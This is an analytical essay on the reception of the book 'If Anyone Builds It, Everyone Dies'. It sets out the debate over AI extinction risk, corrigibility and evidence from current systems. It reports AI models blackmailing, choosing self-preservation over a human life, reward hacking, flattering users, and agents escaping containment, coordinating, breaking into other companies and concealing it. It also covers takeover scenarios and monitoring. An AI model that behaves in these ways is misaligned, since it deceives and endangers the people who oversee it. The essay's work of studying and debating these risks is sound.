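This is a little unfair to the authors, who do argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals. Their case is weaker for the further claim that nobody could build a superintelligence that only answers questions. Piper also concedes that companies want AI employees that act independently, so they may not build the safer machine even if it is possible.

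When Changing Lanes reposted its review, the reviewer disclosed a new Anthropic result that might count against the review. Anthropic had AI models grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a negative grade would get a transcript's author "punished", and 3% of the time when a positive grade would. They evidently changed their grades to spare the author, which is some evidence that they act on preferences, but a preference about one grading task falls far short of a long-term plan.

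Piper guesses that the leading companies will build AIs that are superintelligent in some ways but far from generally superintelligent. She describes this as accepting the book's title and betting that no one will build "it". That overstates her agreement with the title, given her doubts about the AI's goals, but the bet itself lowers only the overall probability of extinction, not the probability of extinction if someone does build it.

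Piper also writes that Yudkowsky prefers blunt demands because he thinks it sounds insane to say that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits, as some AI safety advocates do. He thinks asking for a ban would be more popular because it matches the size of the danger. Duleba defended MIRI's tone in a similar way in 2024. Piper reports that the Pew Research Center found 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. This shows that warnings have an audience, but not that a ban would win more support than moderate rules. Piper says she has no idea who is right.

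Some of the general press was harsher about the writing. Piper quotes the New York Times, which wrote that the book "reads like a Scientology manual". A reader could share this complaint about style and still believe every premise.

### The questions Kraus and Marcus leave open

Kraus wrote in Lawfare in December 2025 that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

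Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment combines the difficulties of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers cannot repair a distant probe, a reactor can run out of control faster than people react, and a security system has to withstand an intelligent attacker. Kraus replies that comparisons can support either side. Yudkowsky and Soares say superintelligence is harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus points out that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while the ancestors of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

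Kraus sees the best reason for hope in using AI to speed up alignment research. The authors answer that an AI able to find the solution alone would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus accepts that today's chatbots make things up and sometimes encourage delusions, but he finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to offer useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

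Kraus treats the book's extinction story as a list of things people could do better to keep the AI from winning. In the story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and uses biology laboratories to start a pandemic. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would make both harder, and cheap AI monitors could read a system's memories and messages for signs of a plot. By then there could also be billions of other capable AIs with reasons to resist Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those AIs to side with each other against people, which again assumes that nobody will have aligned them.

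Kraus also finds the world around Sable too passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famously difficult mathematical problem. Yet in the story its makers do no real safety testing, no country has meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus expects job losses, scams and accidents to alarm people well before then. The authors reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim he thinks would need a book of its own.

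Uncertainty about three questions adds up quickly. Suppose everyone dies only if all three turn out badly. Someone who gives each a 90% chance of turning out badly, assuming the earlier ones have, should put the chance of extinction at about 73%. To reach the 99.5% that Roose remembers Yudkowsky giving him, the three chances would have to average more than 99.8%. Kraus calls such confidence "premature", but he also thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

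Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, accepts even less of the book's argument. According to Mowshowitz, Marcus agrees that AI could go rogue, that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should worry more. But he doesn't accept that a smarter AI would inevitably win, or that it would inevitably try to eliminate people. On the second point, he argues that existing systems have shown no malice. Mowshowitz replies that the authors predicted indifference, not malice.

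Marcus also objects that the book's scenario depends on a string of improbable events. If an AI needs five steps to succeed and each has a 40% chance, its overall chance is only about 1%. Mowshowitz replies that Sable tries many things at once and needs only some of them to work. If it has five separate plans, each with a 40% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. These numbers are invented, and the second calculation assumes that a failed plan doesn't warn people about the others. Marcus expects people to unite once they know they are under attack. Mowshowitz doubts it, and says many people would probably suspect a rogue AI without stopping it.

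Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2025) applies to the book's authors Arthur C. Clarke's saying that a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, but very probably wrong when he calls something impossible. This implies that readers should trust the authors' warning that AI could kill everyone more than their dismissal of certain safety strategies. The saying is only a rule of thumb, and Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. But the book's conclusion can be nearly certain only if its dismissal of those strategies is nearly certain too.

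The blogger Nostream puts the chance of extinction from AI at between 10% and 20%, arguing that readers should lower their estimate if the book is wrong at any one of several points. Mowshowitz objects that refuting one step in the argument doesn't make the world safe, because there may be other routes to disaster.

### MacAskill and Bensinger

Will MacAskill's disagreement with MIRI led to the longest exchange. He praised the authors for saying plainly what they believe, but thought their arguments were worse than he expected.

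He considers evolution a poor guide to how hard alignment is, because developers can try to make an AI's goals hold up in new situations, while evolution was not an attempt to produce creatures that would keep maximising their descendants in new surroundings. Developers can test an AI in many environments, including ones designed to catch it misbehaving, shape its behaviour in detail, partly inspect its workings and train away any desire for power. He also rejects arguments based on the number of possible goals, since the fact that most directions in which someone can fire a gun miss the target is little evidence about where a person who is aiming will hit.

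Rob Bensinger replied on his own behalf, with help from MIRI colleagues. He agreed that developers have tools evolution lacked, but thought those tools were very unlikely to be enough for companies racing to build superintelligence. He thought the companies' patches tend to hide a problem without removing its cause. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms accepted the point about the gun. He wrote that the size of the space of possible goals proves little unless developers are also bad at aiming for the goals they want, which he thinks they are.

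MacAskill thought the book skipped the most important period, when AIs are between human ability and strong superintelligence. In that period, people might align one generation of AIs, use it to help align the next, and so on. Bensinger compared this to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, tests on a general who can't yet seize power may not reveal what he will do when he can. Bensinger thought a slower approach would help very little.

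The comparison with a general illustrates a real difficulty, but it leaves out the help with alignment that MacAskill expects from AIs. Bensinger replied that AIs too weak to be dangerous would either get stuck on alignment or give confident but wrong answers, and that stronger ones might sabotage the work. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of this.

#### An AI that prefers a salary

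MacAskill also distinguished imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment. He imagined a superintelligence that wants only paperclips but is averse to risk, so it prefers a guaranteed amount of resources to an even chance of twice as much or nothing. It might work for people for a salary instead of attempting a takeover that could fail.

The idea can be written as a comparison. Let q be the chance that people keep paying the AI, r the chance that a takeover succeeds, and u the value the AI places on an amount of resources. If a failed deal and a failed takeover both leave it with nothing, it cooperates when:

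**q × u(salary) > r × u(everything)**

For a very risk-averse AI, a good salary is worth almost as much as everything, so the choice depends mainly on whether q is greater than r. An AI with a 95% chance of being paid and a 60% chance of winning would cooperate. If its chance of winning rose to 99%, it would rebel.

Bensinger and Harms both disputed q, arguing that a cautious AI could find it safer to take control because people might switch it off or build a rival. A researcher who was writing a paper on the subject with MacAskill agreed that the plan works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. But he thought this might well be true of moderately powerful AIs, whose work could help prevent more dangerous ones. The plan therefore offers little protection against the superintelligence the book is about, though it may offer some against earlier, weaker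 AIs.

Harms also conceded a related point, that an AI powerful enough to disempower people might not cause a catastrophe even if its alignment was imperfect. He had believed it always would, but MacAskill made him see a probable exception in Harms's own research on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. An almost corrigible AI might leave people in charge, and they could then fix its remaining flaws. Harms apologised to those who hope for gradual progress.

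Harms, a MIRI researcher, gives careful training for corrigibility a "nonzero chance" of producing a semi-safe AGI with current techniques. He also thinks an attempt would have a significant chance of killing everyone, and he doubts that the leading companies would be careful enough. "Nonzero" is compatible with extreme pessimism, and he was writing about AGI, not superintelligence. But he did change his mind about a step in the argument in response to a review.

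#### What MacAskill wanted governments to do

In much of his reply, Bensinger attacked a position MacAskill did not hold. MacAskill had called the proposed ban extremely unlikely, possibly harmful and a distraction from other work. Bensinger took him to be telling governments to sit back while companies raced ahead. Harms had warned Bensinger that a draft seemed too aggressive. Bensinger and Harms both later apologised for the misreading.

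MacAskill answered that he wanted society to have the option of slowing AI down, and that he supported government monitoring of computing power. He described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and said several other researchers broadly shared this view. His own estimate is towards the lower end. He had given 1% to 10% on a podcast. In another comment he put the risk a little below 20%, but that figure includes futures in which people survive and almost everything of value is lost.

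He wanted people to try "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a bit. Harms basically agreed, as long as the measures include shutting down advanced training runs.

### Whether a ban requires near-certainty

Bensinger had also argued that MacAskill's hopes depended on several disputed assumptions, and that nobody could easily be more than 90% confident in all of them together. That would leave at least a 10% chance of ruin, he argued, and people would not let their family board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Piper attributes to Yudkowsky the similar argument that engineers can investigate a plane with an even chance of crashing, but they should ground it first.

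If this reasoning is right, MIRI does not need near-certainty to justify its policy. MIRI's governance team said much the same in its draft agreement. MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that this was not the claim he had argued against. He accepted that someone could, without contradiction, believe in a 10% risk that only a global moratorium could reduce, but said he knew nobody who did.

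A plane on the ground is also an easier case because its owners can cancel the flight. Campaigners have to persuade rival governments, and their effort might achieve more elsewhere. Their choice depends on how much each measure would reduce the risk and how likely they are to get it. The numbers in this table are all invented. Each campaigner thinks a campaign for a ban has a 5% chance of success and one for smaller measures has a 70% chance.

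| Campaigner | Risk if nothing changes | Risk with smaller measures | Risk with a ban | Expected reduction from campaigning for smaller measures | Expected reduction from campaigning for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain of doom | 98% | 96% | 10% | 1.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Less worried, hopeful about smaller measures | 15% | 6% | 3% | 6.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Less worried, but thinks smaller measures hardly help | 10% | 9.5% | 1% | 0.35 points | 0.45 points |

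All three would be safer with a ban, so all three might accept one if governments offered it and the benefits they lost were small enough. Only the first and third should campaign for a ban ahead of smaller measures. The third is the person MacAskill said he had never met. This person differs from the second in being more pessimistic about smaller measures, not in thinking the danger is greater.

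One reviewer wanted the authors to ask for something more achievable, since even a 1% reduction in risk is worth having. Mowshowitz replies that the authors think such measures would hardly change the outcome, so from their point of view they should ask for what would work. He expects smaller measures to help more than the authors do, and thinks people who agree with him should say so while also supporting the larger demand.

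In a later conversation with Buck Shlegeris, Bensinger said it mattered far more to MIRI whether people supported a possible halt, monitoring and government involvement than whether they put the risk at 20% to 50% or much higher. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims matter most for decisions. But he said Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to put a much stronger claim at the centre of their book and had failed to justify it, so reviewers were entitled to answer that claim. Bensinger accepted this. He was treating Yudkowsky's and Soares's certainty as less important than the book's title suggests, though he was not saying that either had become less certain.

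MacAskill thinks the stronger claim can do harm. He had tried to persuade a potential donor, who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety, to start giving. The donor took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously, but assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big factor in that assumption. His example is a single conversation, its link to the article is a guess, and he remained agnostic about whether the authors' message does more good than harm overall.

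## How the authors responded to new evidence

Reviewers such as MacAskill doubted that the book's arguments justify its confidence. In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, made the more damaging complaint that nothing people could observe in present AI systems would count against the book's thesis. If they are right, it means little that MIRI kept its view through the events after 2023, because none of those events could have weakened it.

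Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Its first sentence says that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, so they have an interest in proving the critics wrong. MIRI's leaders also have a stake in the dispute, so readers have to judge both sides by their arguments.

### Alien drives or human ones

Barnett and colleagues accept that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. They want a theory of deep learning that makes testable predictions about weaker systems. The book's thesis is about existing training methods, so they expected experiments on existing models. In the chapter on why training does not determine an AI's goals, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, and "effectively zero" empirical research.

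They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events after the fact. They say the two men predicted neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to act in a friendly way, then claimed their theory had always allowed for both. Yudkowsky has admitted misjudging neural networks, but in the 2021 chat, before ChatGPT appeared, he had explained why he discounted good behaviour by weaker systems.

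Most of the authors' evidence from real systems is in the online supplement, where they list six cases:

- Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, resorted to blackmail and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a person to save themselves, in a scenario Anthropic had made up.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".
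- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and quite unlike what we should see if making AIs nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare. Collier had made a similar objection, that chatbots as hostile as Sydney had almost disappeared.

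A LessWrong user who signs as S.K. answered the essay passage by passage. S.K. points out that one version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it on Reddit, which is hard to explain as a human motive. Someone at xAI had apparently told Grok only not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and hardly any person would respond to that by playing Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the strange things AIs do when users deliberately feed them bizarre inputs. Barnett and colleagues object that a superintelligence need not operate among people who choose its inputs to trip it up, but Grok behaved strangely even though xAI wasn't trying to trip it up.

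"Alien" is too vague for these cases to settle the matter. If it covers both flattery and an obsession with spirals, it is hard to think of misbehaviour it would exclude. But the argument for extinction requires only drives that nobody intended, and OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to encourage delusions. One reader of the essay on the EA Forum called alienness a red herring, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

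That defence is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want people to enhance human intelligence. Barnett and colleagues ask why superintelligent humans would be acceptable if equally human-like AIs would not. S.K. replies that an enhanced person could not destroy and rebuild civilisation alone, and would keep most human instincts. S.K. also thinks an AI with human drives would be little safer, since aligning it might be no easier than stopping Germans from embracing Nazism.

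### How much training controls

MacAskill had said that developers have tools evolution lacked. Barnett and colleagues give a more specific reason to distrust the comparison between evolution and AI training. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds much less information than the brain and does not record what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. Evolution is therefore more like training an algorithm that later trains a network, so unexpected quirks in the resulting network should not be surprising.

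They think a closer parallel is how a person learns during life. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. offers extramarital sex as a counterexample, presumably because many people who grew up hearing that it was wrong have it anyway. Both observations can be right, since upbringing may predict what people believe better than what they do under strong temptation. MIRI worries most about what an AI will do once it can get away with anything.

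S.K. mentions some evidence that supports Barnett's side. Tim Hua found that, as of late August 2025, the model least likely to induce psychosis in users was Kimi K2, from China. Its developers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on its own criticism, not on pleasing people. Different training evidently produced different behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that developers who rewarded approval got flattery, so training produced something they didn't want. But someone who knew what each company rewarded might have predicted both results.

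Barnett and colleagues also rely on Barnett's earlier argument that developers can fix each version's faults in the next. They say OpenAI made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without discovering a general solution to alignment. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They say Microsoft is already in that position, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world.

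Yudkowsky and Soares use the dragon comparison in the supplement too, writing that the grown dragons will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether slow growth would make dragons safer, because there are no dragons. S.K. defends Yudkowsky and Soares with *AI 2027*, in which a company works through several generations of AI and notices serious misalignment only at the fourth. *AI 2027* is also fiction, so it has the same weakness as the dragon comparison.

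A commenter on *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* accepts that AIs that cannot yet kill people differ from AIs that can, but says the two may be similar in the ways that matter. The commenter compares this to a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too, and argues that an abstract argument that conditions will differ does not show that this difference is likely to be fatal.

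### What evidence could refute

The charge of unfalsifiability is easier to judge when split into three questions. Could evidence refute the conditional claim before superintelligence exists? Could evidence refute the premises? Have Yudkowsky and Soares said what would make them less confident?

Nobody can test the conditional claim directly without building a superintelligence, and people would survive to see the result only if the claim were false. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research scientists give a dated version, expecting "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. That forecast could fail by 2030, but only if someone develops such an AI before then.

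The claim that AI will cause extinction is hard to test in advance, but that doesn't make it meaningless. One EA Forum reader argued that if a danger follows logically from what AIs will be able to do, it is silly to object that nobody has observed it yet. The reader added that when researchers do produce an example of deception, people dismiss it as artificial. Someone else offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or what they supposedly imply. A bet on when strong AI will arrive can be settled, but it wouldn't show whether that AI would be lethal, and nobody could collect winnings after extinction if the bet were on that instead.

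The premises are more open to evidence. The left column of the table lists the four points in *The Problem* that lead to MIRI's conclusion. The other two columns are illustrations that MIRI has not endorsed.

| MIRI's premise | What would count against it before superintelligence | How well people could test it early |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress has no ceiling at the human level | Progress stalls near human ability for many years despite far more computing power | Well |
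| A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals | AIs finish long, difficult projects but give up as soon as anything blocks them | Fairly well |
| It would very likely pursue the wrong goals | Researchers correctly predict, again and again, how AIs will act in new situations as they become more capable | Partly |
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal | AIs with bad goals and great advantages in ability keep losing to people and other AIs | Hardly |

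MIRI's premise that AI would not level off near the ability of ordinary experts has held up well. *An AI extinction alarm meets 481 million transcripts* (Linford, 2026), a daily newsletter issue, carries the previous day's headline about how a swarm of 10,000 AI agents solved Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow.

Near-certainty depends more on the premise about wrong goals, which people can test only in part. S.K. says that anyone who rejects the book's argument must believe either that extremely powerful minds are impossible, that tests on weak AIs make alignment easy, or that alignment carries over easily from one AI to the next. Researchers can investigate the last two claims now. For example, they could train a model to have a harmless goal, predict how it will act after much more training, and check the prediction. Repeatedly correct predictions would be evidence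 against MIRI's view, though Yudkowsky could still say that the final step to an AI able to take over would be different. The charge that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" is therefore too strong for its premises but partly justified for that final step.

Yudkowsky and Soares have told critics less about what would change their minds. The January 2024 promise to take real progress on alignment into account came from a colleague, who didn't say how to measure that progress or how much it would lower confidence.

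If the six listed cases favour the theory of alien drives, a long period without bad behaviour should favour the opposite theory. But S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying there is a "decent chance" that companies will eventually get AI-induced psychosis under control, with patches that push the weirdness "further from view". If the patches fail, Yudkowsky has more evidence of alien drives. He deserves some credit for saying in advance that they might work, but an optimist would also expect them to work, so their success would not show which view is right. Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite this as an example of their complaint.

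### The book's first anniversary

On 16 September 2026, a year after their book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares published a LessWrong post with the writer Duncan Sabien, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They offered 1,000 free e-books "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Reviewing the year, they describe AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that could do hours of programming work. They say Anthropic then "stumbled upon" hacking ability equal to a nation state's in its Mythos model, and started a project in April to head off a cybersecurity crisis.

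They focus mostly on what happened at OpenAI. By their account, agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, were active online in large numbers by June and were hacking other companies by July. Gioino reports that in the best-known case, about 700 of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and many tried to hide what they had done. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, adds that the agents had communicated and worked together beforehand, and that Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from supposedly secure environments.

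Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write that groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and investigated their own mortality. The agents also argued, chose leaders and sometimes sacrificed themselves. This is much better evidence than a chatbot with a strange persona, because the agents pursued something their developers did not want, over a long period and despite obstacles. Self-sacrifice also fits MIRI's account, because an AI that values survival only as a means to its goal has no reason to protect itself when its destruction would serve that goal better.

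The incidents provide less evidence about the rest of the argument. Cheating on tasks is reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Barnett and colleagues had named this among the most plausible future risks. Nobody has reported that the agents meant to kill anyone, and the agents were too weak to keep control of what they had gained. The authors did not offer Sable's escape as a prediction, so they cannot count its resemblance to these events as a successful forecast.

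Barnett's side could cite the break-in as support. They expected an intermediate period in which AIs could get out of one company and into another but could not take over the world, giving developers a chance to find the fault and fix it. However, their hopes depend on developers noticing and reporting problems promptly. Yudkowsky and his co-authors say that OpenAI disclosed only part of what had happened at the end of July, more than two months after the first agents escaped, and that in August people learned things had been much worse than its first statements implied. If their account is accurate, developers did have a chance to learn from mistakes, but OpenAI was slow to share what it learned.

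Both sides therefore expected events like this summer's, but they disagree about what happens next. MIRI's premise about goals will look weaker if companies stop such behaviour in today's systems and it does not return in much more capable ones, and stronger if it keeps coming back in forms that are harder to detect.

Soares said the break-in gave him hope because, Gioino reports, it publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm. His hope was about people's response, not the technology, and it had some basis. Members of Congress demanded urgent action after the attack, according to Hiscott and colleagues, and Representative Brad Sherman had already held up the book in Congress in January.

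Soares also admitted to one tactical misjudgement. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, contacted him a day or two before resigning in September, and Soares suggested that he consider organising his colleagues instead. Coxon resigned anyway and posted that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which brought Soares's warnings a wider audience. Soares said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored his advice.

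### Good behaviour in everyday use

Other people saw no sign of catastrophe in 2026. The critic and artist Eryk Salvaggio called it "the year of rogue AI that wasn't" in *Things I Read About AI in 2026* (Salvaggio, 2026), and was relieved that the Vatican had described AI as a tool for consolidating power. The news site Zeteo printed both views in September. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) called for immediate action on the warning signs, and the technology critic Paris Marx was to answer Soares the next day.

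The best evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view is how AIs behave most of the time. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AIs every day, in situations that never came up in training and often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Companies trained them to imitate people and sound friendly, so an AI's assurance that it is friendly is weak evidence about its goals. Many different goals could make an AI act friendly while it is weak, and Yudkowsky and Soares think most of those goals would be fatal if a much more capable AI pursued them hard.

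Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison leaves out that people have long experience of other humans, including some who had the power to do harm and didn't use it, but no experience of an AI that could turn on them without risk to itself. S.K. makes the related point that no present model could survive without people or take over, so one with bad goals would gain nothing by trying.

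The question is how surprising good behaviour would be if the authors were right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, makes this explicit:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the theory is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)**

Suppose someone is 95% sure, or odds of 19 to 1, that training gives AIs dangerous goals. The probabilities in this table are invented.

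| Evidence | Chance if goals are dangerous | Chance if goals are safe | New confidence that goals are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour | 10% | 1% | about 99.5% |
| No serious misbehaviour | 90% | 99% | about 94.5% |
| No serious misbehaviour, if a critic is right that dangerous goals would usually show | 30% | 99% | about 85% |

If Yudkowsky and Soares expected weak AIs with dangerous goals to behave well most of the time, they can consistently treat a break-in as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. They cannot treat good behaviour as no evidence. Barnett's side would dispute the 90%, which becomes harder to defend each year as agents become more capable and have more opportunities to do harm. However, a single explanation, that the AIs are still too weak to gain from misbehaving, could account for a billion friendly conversations, so they do not count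 as a billion separate tests.

Anthropic supplied some evidence of this kind in September 2026. In the same days that Coxon resigned, it said that a scan of 481 million transcripts had found no evidence of agents coordinating, as Linford reports. If the transcripts were a random sample and the scan would have caught every case, statisticians' "rule of three" gives a rough upper limit, at 95% confidence, on how often such coordination happens:

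**3 / 481,000,000, or about 1 in 160 million transcripts**

If the scan would have caught only one case in a hundred, the limit rises to about 1 in 1.6 million. Both rates are low, so the result is good evidence that coordination was uncommon in the activity Anthropic searched. But Anthropic was checking its own systems, and OpenAI's agents had coordinated that summer. The scan also could not show what the same models would do if they were able to take over.

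Soares sounded no less sure after this, since his "more than 50%" and his comparison with playing Magnus Carlsen both date from October. He also described the escape of a real AI as "an intelligence explosion", though he may already have believed this when he wrote the book.

Someone who is already nearly certain cannot become much more certain. Evidence ten times more likely if they are right than if they are wrong would raise their confidence only from 99% to about 99.9%, which would be hard to notice in an interview. Lowering it to 50% would take evidence 99 times more likely if they are wrong. Good behaviour by weak AIs cannot be evidence that strong for someone who expected to see it either way.
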